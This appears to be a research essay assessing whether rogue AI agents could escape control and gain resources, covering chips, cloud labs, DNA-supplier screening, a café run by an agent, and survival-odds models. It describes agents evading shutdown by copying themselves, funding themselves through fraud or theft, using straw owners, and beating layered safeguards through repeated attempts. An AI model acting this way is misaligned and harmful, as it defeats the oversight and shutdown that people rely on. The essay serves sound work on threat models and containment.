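Much of the disagreement over whether chip sales to rogue agents could be shut off is about how many chips the agents could get. People who doubt that sales could be shut off mostly accept that governments could keep the agents away from most of the world's chips, and that the agents' share would shrink as new chips replaced old ones. People who think sales could be shut off mean that the agents would never get enough chips to compete with large companies. Both can be right, because agents might keep a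 few dozen machines hidden but would struggle to hide tens of thousands of chips.

A machine with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight average American homes, and could run in an ordinary office with good cooling. The 32,000 chips in the largest training run would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small city, and any landlord or power company would notice.

The need for computing power therefore doesn't stop an agent with no sponsor from running on one machine, if it has around $16,000 a month. It would probably stop the agent from running on 10,000 chips. Whether it would do so at scales in between is uncertain, and depends largely on whether anyone has started looking for the agent. An agent that only bought access to a model could manage on a few hundred dollars a month, but the seller could cut it off.

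### Making chips

All these workarounds rely on chips that have already been made. Making new ones is far harder because so few companies supply the chips, memory and machines involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Each machine costs around $200 million or more, and ASML sold 44 of them in 2024.

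Building a chip factory takes years, even with money and political support. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024, even though it had decades of experience, a willing government and Apple as a customer. An agent might draw up the plans faster, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set, for ASML to deliver its lithography machines and for engineers to adjust thousands of steps until most of the chips work. Even in a finished factory, making a chip takes months.

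China's attempt to build its own extreme ultraviolet machine is a useful comparison, because the Chinese government has money, land, laboratories and the power to keep secrets. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and hadn't yet produced a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. An agent without a sponsor would have to do the same work with fewer resources while hiding from the authorities.

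The one workaround known to have worked is to have an existing factory make the chips for a front company. TSMC is not allowed to make advanced AI chips for Huawei, a Chinese technology company under American sanctions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had nevertheless filled another Chinese firm's order for more than two million chip components, which ended up with Huawei. The arrangement came to light in 2024, when a Canadian company took apart a Huawei product and found components made by TSMC. Huawei had its own chip designers and billions of dollars. An agent could perhaps design the chips itself, but a chip factory's salespeople would still want to meet a customer with a credible business, and the order would take months to fill.

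Data centres are easier to build than chip factories, but just as hard to conceal. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 GPUs in an old factory in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. It brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for a full connection to the power grid. In 2025 an environmental group photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. Local residents protested, and the dispute became national news.

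An agent inside a large AI company does not need to build its own computing infrastructure, so the scarcity of chips does not protect against it. The only protection here is the company's monitoring of its own machines.

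## Laboratory work and making physical things

Hiring more staff can shorten the queue at a permit office, but it doesn't make bacteria grow faster. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach the strength that engineers design for. Experimenters also often need to see one result before they can plan the next test, whereas an agent can fill in a dozen permit applications on the same day.

Two kinds of limits slow physical work. Some depend on other people. A laboratory may refuse the agent as a customer, have no free machine or be unable to get the materials. An agent with money, a sponsor or a convincing lie may get around these limits. Others come from the process itself, such as the time a cell culture takes to grow. The agent can't shorten that time in the same ways, but it may find a way to learn the same thing from fewer tests.

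Suppose a project needs n rounds of experiments. In each round, a person would spend h days on design and analysis, and an agent does this k times faster. Arranging the work takes a days and the physical process takes b days. The whole project then takes:

T = n(h/k + a + b)

As an invented example, suppose a project takes ten rounds of testing, each with 10 days of thinking (h), 10 days of waiting for laboratory service (a) and 5 days for the test itself (b). A human team needs 250 days. An agent that thinks 100 times faster needs 151, or 61 if it also has a laboratory available that cuts the wait to 1 day per round. Even with instant thought and instant service, the ten rounds would take 50 days. The agent can go below that only by reducing the number of rounds or finding a quicker test.

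Drug development shows how the two limits combine. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to choose a candidate drug for a lung disease and announced it in 2021. It published the first results from patients with the disease in 2025. Each patient in that trial took the drug for 12 weeks. Most of the four years in between went to safety studies, approvals, manufacturing and finding patients, so access caused much more of the delay than treatment did.

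### Ordering the parts by mail

Some people think a sufficiently intelligent system would need hardly any rounds of lab work. The best-known version of this argument is in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagines a system with internet access that emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they're dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds better machines, and the system soon no longer needs human infrastructure.

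The argument has four premises:

1. The system can predict, from what is already known, which molecules will do what it wants.
2. Firms will make and ship them.
3. A person will combine them correctly without understanding what they are for.
4. The result works almost the first time, well enough to build the next stage.

An agent's access depends on whether firms will ship materials and whether people will mix them. Agents can probably already hire someone to empty two vials into a beaker, which is a simple errand. The argument relies mostly on the system predicting results and succeeding on the first attempt, which would let it avoid the limits of nature.

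Yudkowsky calls the plan a lower bound on what such a system could do. Showing that this plan would fail therefore doesn't refute his wider claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some route. He also has in mind something far more intelligent than today's agents, so his argument could be right about a later generation of AI and still have little bearing on the current one.

Yudkowsky's best evidence is protein folding. Critics used to tell him that even a superintelligence might be unable to work out a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, did this for a large share of proteins. People who declare a prediction problem impossible have often been wrong. But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades. Nobody has comparable data on self-copying molecular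 machines of the kind he describes, because nobody has built one.

Critics say the system would therefore have to experiment. Physicists know well enough which laws govern atoms, but solving the equations exactly for a large molecule takes far too much computing power. They use approximations instead, and rely on experiments to learn where the approximations fail. Defenders of the argument reply that a system could check an approximation against a more exact calculation or against published measurements. They add that it would need to simulate only the basic parts in detail. Chip designers similarly simulate one transistor in detail and then treat it as a simple component in a circuit.

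The comparison with circuits works less well for new kinds of machines. An experienced engineer's circuit board often works the first time because other people have already tested every component on it, whereas a designer of molecular machines has no catalogue of tested parts.

Theory can miss practical problems, as an attempt to build with diamond shows. In the 2000s, researchers calculated how a microscopic tool might place pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham began experiments in 2008. After ten months it had only a few poor images of the surface, and it switched to silicon. One problem was that the microscope's tip kept losing its shape, and each time the researchers had to move it to a piece of metal to restore it and then move it back. Little in the calculations for diamond suggested these difficulties, though a better theorist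 might have chosen silicon from the start.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the objection about experiments in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argue that such thinkers can wait much less by getting more out of old data, finding quicker tests, running many rough tests at once, or building a device that works whichever of several guesses is correct.

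In the formula, most of these methods reduce n, and a quicker test reduces b. They are sensible, and good human scientists already use them. The supplement's main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget because researchers kept improving their methods. Most of the mapping took place in the last two years, but the project still took 13 years because the better methods and machines had to be developed first.

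### How much testing can prediction save?

Recent results suggest that prediction can remove most, but not all, of the tests in a familiar field. In 2025 Chai Discovery reported a trial of Chai-2, its model for designing antibodies, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target. The company tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs stuck, whereas earlier computational methods often succeeded less than 0.1% of the time.

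A search that once needed thousands of candidates may now need 20. But researchers still had to test the designs in the laboratory to find out which worked, and for half of the targets none did. If every design had the same 16% chance of working, 20 designs would have produced at least one success for 97% of targets. The model was evidently good at some targets and poor at others, and researchers could tell which only by testing. Binding to a target is also only the first requirement for a useful antibody.

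The mail-order idea already works for ordinary objects. Online factories cut metal parts and assemble circuit boards from a customer's design files, often within a week or two. An agent that wanted a hundred weather stations could order the boards and cases and pay someone to assemble them. It could expect most of the stations to work after a revision or two, because it would be combining parts whose behaviour manufacturers have published. The agent should expect more rounds of testing the further a design departs from such parts.

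### A laboratory that takes orders from a model

An agent can get experiments done without finding its own technicians. Contract laboratories run experiments to order, and cloud laboratories run them on remotely controlled machines. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, is the most detailed record of an AI model using a cloud laboratory. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to one in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

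The task was to reduce the cost of making proteins with machinery extracted from cells rather than living cells. GPT-5 wrote recipes for plates with 384 tiny wells, and a program checked that the laboratory's machines could carry out the recipes. Robots then mixed the ingredients, kept them warm for about 20 hours and measured how much of a glowing test protein each well produced. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

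The project went through six rounds in six months. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures in their results section, but more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in their discussion section. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the larger figures. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

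GPT-5 doesn't deserve credit for the whole saving. The higher yield alone would have cut the cost per gram by about 21%, and the rest came from a cheaper mixture. More than 90% of the cost of the earlier record came from the cell extract and the DNA. The best new mixtures used less of both, but the laboratory's standard procedure, not GPT-5, had set those amounts. People also improved the extract and changed the DNA halfway through. In the same period, GPT-5 gained internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. The biggest improvement came after all these changes, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

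People did a good deal of the work:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing mixtures and interpreting results | GPT-5 |
| Mixing, incubating and measuring | Robots |
| Writing the robots' instructions | Ginkgo staff |
| Preparing, loading and unloading materials | People |
| Growing bacteria and extracting their machinery | People |
| Buying new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested | People |
| Making the DNA in bulk | An outside company |
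| Retesting the best mixtures in tubes | People |

Some of these jobs required judgment. In the first round, identical wells often gave very different results, a problem GPT-5 recorded in its notes. Staff found that some solutions were too concentrated for the machines to dispense accurately and others were forming solids. After they adjusted the solutions, typical variation within a plate fell to 17%, from over 40% in some early results. GPT-5's requests also included several enzymes that nobody could buy.

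The timing suggests that limited laboratory access slowed the project more than the biology did. Six 20-hour incubations took five days in total, about 3% of the project's six months. Growing the bacteria also took time, but much of the rest was spent running tens of thousands of mixtures through a limited number of machines, preparing materials and improving the process. Incubations sometimes lasted 30 hours because the laboratory was busy with other customers. An agent with more machines and staff could have finished much sooner, but it would have had far less room to speed up a process that takes a month per round.

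Even a real experiment can be a poor guide to the next one, so simulations of these experiments need checking too. The mixture that was cheapest in tubes produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells, probably because less oxygen reached it. Another mixture did just as well in tubes but produced 0.72 in the wells. These results all came from one test protein. When the researchers tried one of the mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six reached a yield high enough to detect with a standard test.

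Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had basic design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells. The error rate was low partly because the checking program rejected many designs before they reached the machines.

Later work is starting to automate setup as well. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes agents that used trial and error, under human supervision, to develop operating procedures for laboratory equipment and a model of how fluids move through it. But some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agents couldn't tell success from failure. People had to supply physical facts that the software couldn't observe. A more intelligent agent would be better at suspecting such faults, but it would still need a camera, another sensor or a person in the room to confirm them.

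The Ginkgo study shows what an agent can do with a willing laboratory and a paying sponsor. It provides no evidence that an agent without a sponsor could become a customer. Ginkgo knew who was behind the orders, and several of its staff spent months making the project work.

### Beginners at the bench

An agent without access to an automated laboratory could try to guide a person through the work. Skilled staff tend to understand what they are making, so an agent trying to hide this might prefer a beginner. Whether a beginner could succeed depends on how much tacit skill the work requires. People learn tacit skills, such as recognising healthy cells under a microscope, by practice and struggle to write them down.

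The evidence looks contradictory at first:

| Study | What beginners did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Biology questions and computer tasks | About 4 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone |
| AISI, written work | Wrote a laboratory procedure | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one, compared with the internet alone |
| AISI, laboratory work | Hard laboratory tasks | Beginners with AI "can succeed", no figures published |
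| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% with the internet alone |

The last row comes from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The tasks modelled parts of the process of producing a virus. Participants received safety training but no technical help from staff.

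Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. In the cell culture task, 69% of the participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through the individual steps of almost every task. But models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the other tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

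So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. A trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't have a huge effect, but only weak evidence about whether they had a modest one.

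The studies seem to contradict each other mostly because they measured different things. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people on work they could do at a computer. AISI's figure of 4.7 is for written procedures, which AISI scored on paper and only sometimes checked in a laboratory. A good procedure is useful, but someone following it can still contaminate the cells. The figure is also an odds ratio, which sounds larger than the change in probability. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 34% of the AI group had done so.

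AISI's claim about laboratory work is harder to assess. AISI reports that beginners can succeed at hard tasks with an AI model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In Hong and colleagues' randomised trial, few participants succeeded, with or without AI. AISI published no success rate or comparison group for its studies, so the two findings are compatible. Its heavier users might also have succeeded more often because they were more determined. In the trial, the participants who used the models most did no better at cell culture.

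Tacit skill may be a weaker barrier than biologists assume, according to an analysis mentioned in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The trial offers some support for this. More than half of the participants without AI taught themselves cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill. However, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of how well newer models reason about laboratory procedures, found them comparatively weak where the answer depended on an expert's sense of the best approach.

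The trial's models are also old. METR (2026) notes that four new leading models came out during the trial, and that trials like this may underestimate AI because people need time to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work. An agent in charge of a project could ask for one at every step. A beginner directed by a capable agent should therefore do better than those in the trial, though nobody has measured how much better.

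Other features of the trial made the task easier than it would be for an agent. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. An agent relying on beginners would first have to find them a laboratory, and most laboratories have people who can recognize the work being done there. An agent with a sponsor can work with trained staff instead, in which case the trial provides almost no evidence about its chances.

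### What suppliers check

Most laboratory supplies are harmless, and a seller needs little more than payment and a delivery address. DNA made to order gets more scrutiny because a few sequences could contribute to something dangerous. A careful supplier uses software to compare the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and a specialist reviews possible matches. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they work for an organisation with a plausible reason to place the order. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group founded in 2009, have agreed to check both sequences and customers.

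The law has mostly left this to the suppliers:

| Place | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | No general duty to screen. A 2024 framework tied federal research money to suppliers that screen, but a May 2025 executive order called for its replacement within 90 days, and the government missed the deadline. A Senate bill would make screening compulsory. |
| European Union | No general duty to screen. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the Parliament and the member states. |
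| United Kingdom | Government guidance since October 2024, which suppliers may choose to follow. |

Other laws restrict the possession and export of certain dangerous organisms and some of their genetic material, so a supplier can still break the law by shipping them. But a rule against shipping a few items doesn't require a supplier to check every order for them.

Tests of voluntary screening have found large gaps. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported an FBI-approved exercise in which they ordered DNA that should have prompted questions. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it. The exercise did not test whether anyone could have made something harmful from the DNA, but it shows that most of these suppliers would have been a weak obstacle. A refusal by the other two would matter more if they warned the rest and somebody investigated.

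Screening software has improved since then. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that it had found weaknesses in several screening programs and worked with their makers to fix them. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the test sequences that the team thought most likely to be dangerous. These improvements help only if suppliers use the software and act on the results.

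These checks look for known dangers and were not designed to determine what an unfamiliar protein would do, so a supplier asked to make one has to rely on knowing its customer. Yudkowsky's premise about shipping is therefore one of the more plausible parts of his argument.

Scientists at contract laboratories are another safeguard. They can ask what an experiment is for, and they may have to satisfy a safety committee and the terms of the laboratory's licences. Cloud laboratories lose part of this protection as they automate. In the Ginkgo study, a program checked that the machines could carry out a recipe and restricted GPT-5 to a list of approved ingredients. Such a list is a strong control because nobody has to judge the customer's intentions, but it suits a project with a narrow aim better than a laboratory that sells general research.

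As with controlled drugs, an agent that orders through its sponsor's account mainly has to get past the sponsor's purchasing controls. An agent with no sponsor has to invent a credible organisation or find a person who belongs to one. This seriously constrains its access to regulated materials wherever suppliers screen properly, but barely affects its access to ordinary supplies.

### Robots in place of hands

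If a robot could do general laboratory work, an agent would not need to find people to do it. Robots already do well at repetitive jobs in places set up for them. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, published in November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time.

General-purpose models do worse when they control a robot themselves. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, also from November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The simulation leaves out problems that physical robots face, such as worn joints and spilled liquids.

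Small failure rates matter in a long procedure. If a procedure has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 96% of the time, it completes all of them only 44% of the time. If it can notice each failure and retry the step once, the figure rises to 97%. Reliability in a factory doesn't translate directly into reliability in a laboratory, because laboratory failures can be harder to retry. A robot that drops a car part can usually pick it up again, but a dropped sample may have taken three weeks to grow, and then the robot has to start the procedure over.

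*LabVLA* (2026), which describes a model trained to control robots for laboratory tasks, gives a similar caution about its own results. It says its tests left out problems such as equipment that drifts out of adjustment, materials that vary from batch to batch, and contamination. It also says that a human operator still has to pick up the pipette, and calls the remaining gap between its tests and trustworthy laboratory work substantial.

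An agent can do some laboratory work without a humanoid robot, though. Ginkgo's machines are specialised instruments joined by robot arms and a track, and they handled hundreds of plates. The people working with them spent much of their time preparing materials and loading and unloading the machines. Loading a machine is similar to packing car parts, so robots will probably take over that job before they can work out why a solution has turned cloudy. As robots take over the loading, fewer people will see what the laboratory is making, and its owner will have to rely more on records of orders and ingredients to notice a project that shouldn't be there.

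## Three goals assessed from start to finish

A real project faces several constraints at once, and they affect each other. For example, an agent that is short of money is more likely to steal, and long delays are riskier for an agent that has stolen. The three goals below require increasing amounts of physical work: keeping one agent running for a year, running a café, and developing and manufacturing a new product.

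Each table gives two verdicts, one for an agent with no sponsor and one for an agent whose sponsor wants it to succeed and can afford the project. A constraint binds if the agent cannot get around it at a price, delay and risk of discovery that the agent can bear. The verdicts are judgments, and some are based on a single case.

### One agent, running for a year

The agent needs about $25 a day for access to a cheap model and a small server, or roughly $9,000 for the year. It needs no premises, staff or permits.

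| Step | Likeliest workaround | Evidence | Time | Who would notice | No sponsor | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First few hundred dollars | Gift or theft | An investor gave a chatbot $50,000 | Days to months | Donor or victim | No obstacle | No obstacle |
| Server | Lenient provider | An agent rented one with Bitcoin | Minutes | Host | No obstacle | No obstacle |
| Model access | Reseller | The same agent bought credits | Minutes | Reseller, model's developer | Exposes | Exposes |
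| $25 a day in income | Fraud, theft or gifts | All 15 businesses in one trial lost money | All year | Customers, victims | Exposes | No obstacle |
| Recovery after a shutdown | Copy at a second provider | Models did well at similar steps in simulations | Hours to days | Both hosts | Slows | No obstacle |

Earning income is the difficult part, because honest work still rarely covers an agent's costs. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR's analysis found that rogue agents could earn significant revenue in existing scam markets. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent built to maximise revenue may also discover that illegal work pays better and turn to crime, even if its developer never intended it to.

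An agent that pays its own running costs in this way has reached the second of the four levels of independence that *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes. At the first level, a sponsor pays for the agent and can switch it off. A second-level agent still stops when its host shuts down the machine, however much money it has saved. At the third level, the agent starts new copies faster than hosts remove them, and at the fourth it also changes its own methods as conditions change.

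The agent's chance of lasting the year is roughly:

P = P_money × P_server × P_model × e × (1 − m)^12

Each of the first three terms is s/(s + d), where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that it leads to fatal discovery. e is the chance that income covers the costs all year, and m is the monthly risk of fatal discovery once the agent is running. The estimates below are invented, and the low ones are unfavourable to the agent.

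| Input | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First money | s = 2%, d = 1%, so 67% | s = 10%, d = 0.1%, so 99% |
| Server | s = 50%, d = 1%, so 98% | s = 90%, d = 0.1%, so 99.9% |
| Model access | s = 50%, d = 1%, so 98% | s = 90%, d = 0.1%, so 99.9% |
| Enough income all year (e) | 10% | 80% |
| Twelve months undiscovered | m = 10%, so 28% | m = 1%, so 89% |
| **Whole chain** | **1.8%** | **70%** |

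Income affects the agent's chance most. Replacing only the low estimate for income with the high one raises that chance from 1.8% to 14%. Doing the same for the monthly risk instead raises it to 5.7%, and doing so for all three set-up steps together raises it to 2.8%.

The true range is probably narrower, because an agent that earns more by theft also runs a higher risk. With the high estimates for set-up, an agent that steals, with an 80% chance of covering its costs and a 10% monthly risk, would last the year 22% of the time. An honest agent with a 10% chance of covering its costs and a 1% monthly risk would last the year 9% of the time. If a donor gave the agent the whole $9,000 at the start, it would need no income, and with a 1% monthly risk it would last the year 88% of the time.

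The agent could stop a model's developer from reading its requests by running a private copy of a mid-sized open model. But that costs about $95,000 a year, more than ten times as much as sending requests to the developer, so the agent would find it far harder to earn enough to cover its costs.

### Running a café

The second goal is to open a small café with two baristas and keep it open for a year.

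| Step | Likeliest workaround | Evidence | Time | Who would notice | No sponsor | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | Investor or theft | Andon Labs gave its shop agent $100,000 | Months | Investors, police | Binds | No obstacle |
| Company and bank account | Straw owner | Criminals have opened accounts in false names | Weeks | Bank, company registry | Exposes | No obstacle |
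| Lease | Person who accepts liability | Andon Labs signed both its leases | Weeks | Landlord | Binds | No obstacle |
| Permits | Applications in the company's name | Mona obtained two | 2 weeks to 4 months | Officials, neighbours | Slows | Slows |
| Staff | Online hiring | Over 100 people applied to Luna | Weeks | Staff, labour inspectors | Exposes | No obstacle |
| Customers | Advertising and special deals | Mona's café had few sales by November | All year | The public | Binds | No obstacle |

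Andon Labs' café in Stockholm comes closest to a full test of this goal, but the company supplied most of what an agent would have lacked on its own. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop* reports that the agent, Mona, received the lease and some starting money only after the premises had been found. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, Andon Labs also told Mona to ask for new tools if it needed them, so people could add missing abilities during the project.

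PYMNTS reports that within days Mona had advertised the jobs, turned down applicants who seemed underqualified for specialty coffee and scheduled interviews. Mona also earned $952 from a customer who bought 300 coffees to give away and $317 from a startup that paid to put its name on a pastry for three months.

The café took in over $4,000 in its first 14 days. Tuutti found that by November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days. Even at $10 each, ten sales a day would bring in about a third of the daily average for those first two weeks. Much of the early trade probably came from curiosity about a café run by software. An agent in hiding couldn't advertise that it ran the café, so it would have to compete as an ordinary one.

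Mona's mistakes wasted money but didn't close the café. According to Andon Labs' account, which Willison quotes, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame", in view of customers. Staff who notice mistakes like these could at any time expose an agent that was pretending to be a human owner.

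The lease and the starting money would probably stop an agent with no sponsor. One person with savings and good credit could solve both problems, but that person would effectively be a sponsor. The agent could try something smaller instead. According to Lichtenberg, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told a business conference that agents do better with simpler operations and that vending machines suit them best. A vending machine needs a site and someone to fill it, but it needs no barista and much less money.

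### From experiments to a product

Suppose an agent wants to develop and sell a longer-lasting bicycle battery. In this invented example, the project takes 20 rounds of tests, each requiring 20 days of human thought, 15 days of waiting for a laboratory and 30 days of charging and discharging. A human team would need about three and a half years. An agent that thinks 100 times faster would need about two and a half years, or less than two if its own laboratory cut the wait to two days. Safety approval and manufacturing would come afterwards.

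| Step | Likeliest workaround | Evidence | Time | Who would notice | No sponsor | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of funding | Investor or large theft | No agent has earned close to enough | Months to years | Investors, police | Binds | No obstacle |
| Laboratory | Contract laboratory | Ginkgo ran GPT-5's experiments for a known partner | Months | Laboratory staff | Exposes | No obstacle |
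| Rounds of testing | Better predictions, parallel tests | Half of Chai-2's targets still yielded nothing | 2 to 3 years | Laboratory staff | Slows | Slows |
| Skilled people on site | Committed proxy | No record of strangers doing this for software | Months | The people themselves | Binds | No obstacle |
| Safety approval | More lenient country | One drug took four years to reach patient results | Months to years | Regulators | Slows | Slows |
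| Manufacture | Contract factory | Huawei got chip parts through another firm's order | Months | Factory, buyers | Exposes | No obstacle |

Slow steps make the steps that expose the agent more dangerous, because they allow more time for it to be discovered. An agent with a 3% monthly risk of being discovered and stopped has a 69% chance of lasting one year, but only a 23% chance of lasting four. It also can't avoid attention at the end, because it has to offer its product to strangers, and the owner of a battery that catches fire will want to know who made it.

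An agent could shorten the project by choosing a product that needs fewer tests. If it had its own laboratory and could predict results well enough to halve the number of rounds of testing, it could finish them in under a year. It would still need funding and people who understand the work, which are the main constraints on an agent with no sponsor.

### What a willing sponsor changes

A sponsor with enough money removes the bottleneck in all five cases judged binding. The sponsor can open the bank account in its own name, cover the starting costs and losses, and give the landlord a tenant with legal standing. Skilled staff will join because they have an employer they can identify and sue. The agent must still wait for permits, tests and safety approval, as a human project would, and the model developer can still read its requests.

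How much a sponsor helps depends on its wealth. A hobbyist could keep one agent running for a year, but might give up on a café that loses money every month. The battery project needs a company or a rich investor. Sponsors can also change their minds. If the goal is harmful, they and their employees can report it, and each has more to lose than the agent does.

Companies may build something close to a self-replicating agent before any agent replicates on its own. If an agent earns more than it costs to run, its owner has a reason to rent more machines for it and let it adjust its methods to increase profits. None of this would require the agent to get past an identity check. The owner could still shut it down, but would lose money by doing so.

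### Do institutions and the physical world set the pace?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that limits outside the AI system will hold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but are much more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools.

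Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they do not think a sufficiently capable system will inevitably gain dangerous amounts of power. They think society can prevent that, and that trying to do so is more promising than relying on a powerful system to have good intentions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI improves more slowly when its mistakes can hurt people. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but took more than two decades because developers could safely make each round of driving only a little more ambitious than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing and economic policy. Even harmless technology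 can take a long time to have an effect. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it.

The other part is about institutions. Organisations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips tried to steal them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Financial controls and safety rules add further protection around important decisions.

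The argument about speed applies well to the battery project. It is much weaker against an agent that only wants to stay switched on, because the agent can rent a server without anyone redesigning a factory. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence concerns how quickly people adopt AI, and an agent in hiding doesn't need people to adopt it.

The attack on Hugging Face also weakens the argument about trust. OpenAI's agents started from a supposedly secure internal environment, so they hadn't earned trust through years of minor tasks. Testing a system before giving it power doesn't help if it can break out during the test. But Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a well-defended institution.

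Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an agent will struggle to recruit committed proxies by talking to them, but it can still pay people who aren't committed. The Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean programmers took a serious risk for modest sums, and recruiting them didn't require superhuman persuasion.

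People who build agents expect faster change. Petersson estimated in June 2026 that an agent could already run a vending machine business, and could run something like Walmart in two years and health care in five. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he named regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world as the obstacles, but he expects change to take years rather than the decades they predict. His café's later results suggest that he may be too optimistic, although a single café is little evidence about an industry.

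Rapid progress in AI models doesn't by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument is about what happens after a model improves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call it strange that some readers came to agree with them after being disappointed by GPT-5. An agent that opened and ran a café with no sponsor would be much better evidence against their argument than another benchmark record. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which may well be right but doesn't affect whether the limits will hold.

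### Small leaks and many attempts

A more serious objection is that even rare failures in layers of protection can be enough, because an agent can retry, copy itself and wait. Suppose an agent faces five independent safeguards, each of which lets through one attempt in ten. Each attempt then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past all five. If a thousand copies make 100 attempts each and failed attempts have no consequences, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

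If each attempt carries a 1% risk of exposing every copy, however, the chance that any copy gets through before exposure is about 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's layers can therefore contain even a persistent agent, but only if institutions investigate failed attempts and tell each other what they find.

The bottlenecks are less likely to contain agents pursuing the easier goals. If 100 independent agents each had a 1.8% chance of lasting a year, as in the low estimate, the chance that at least one would last that long would be 84%. *Self-Sovereign Agent* similarly argues that control by cloud companies and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". Running many copies would help less with the battery project, because they would all be looking for scarce funding and trustworthy staff.

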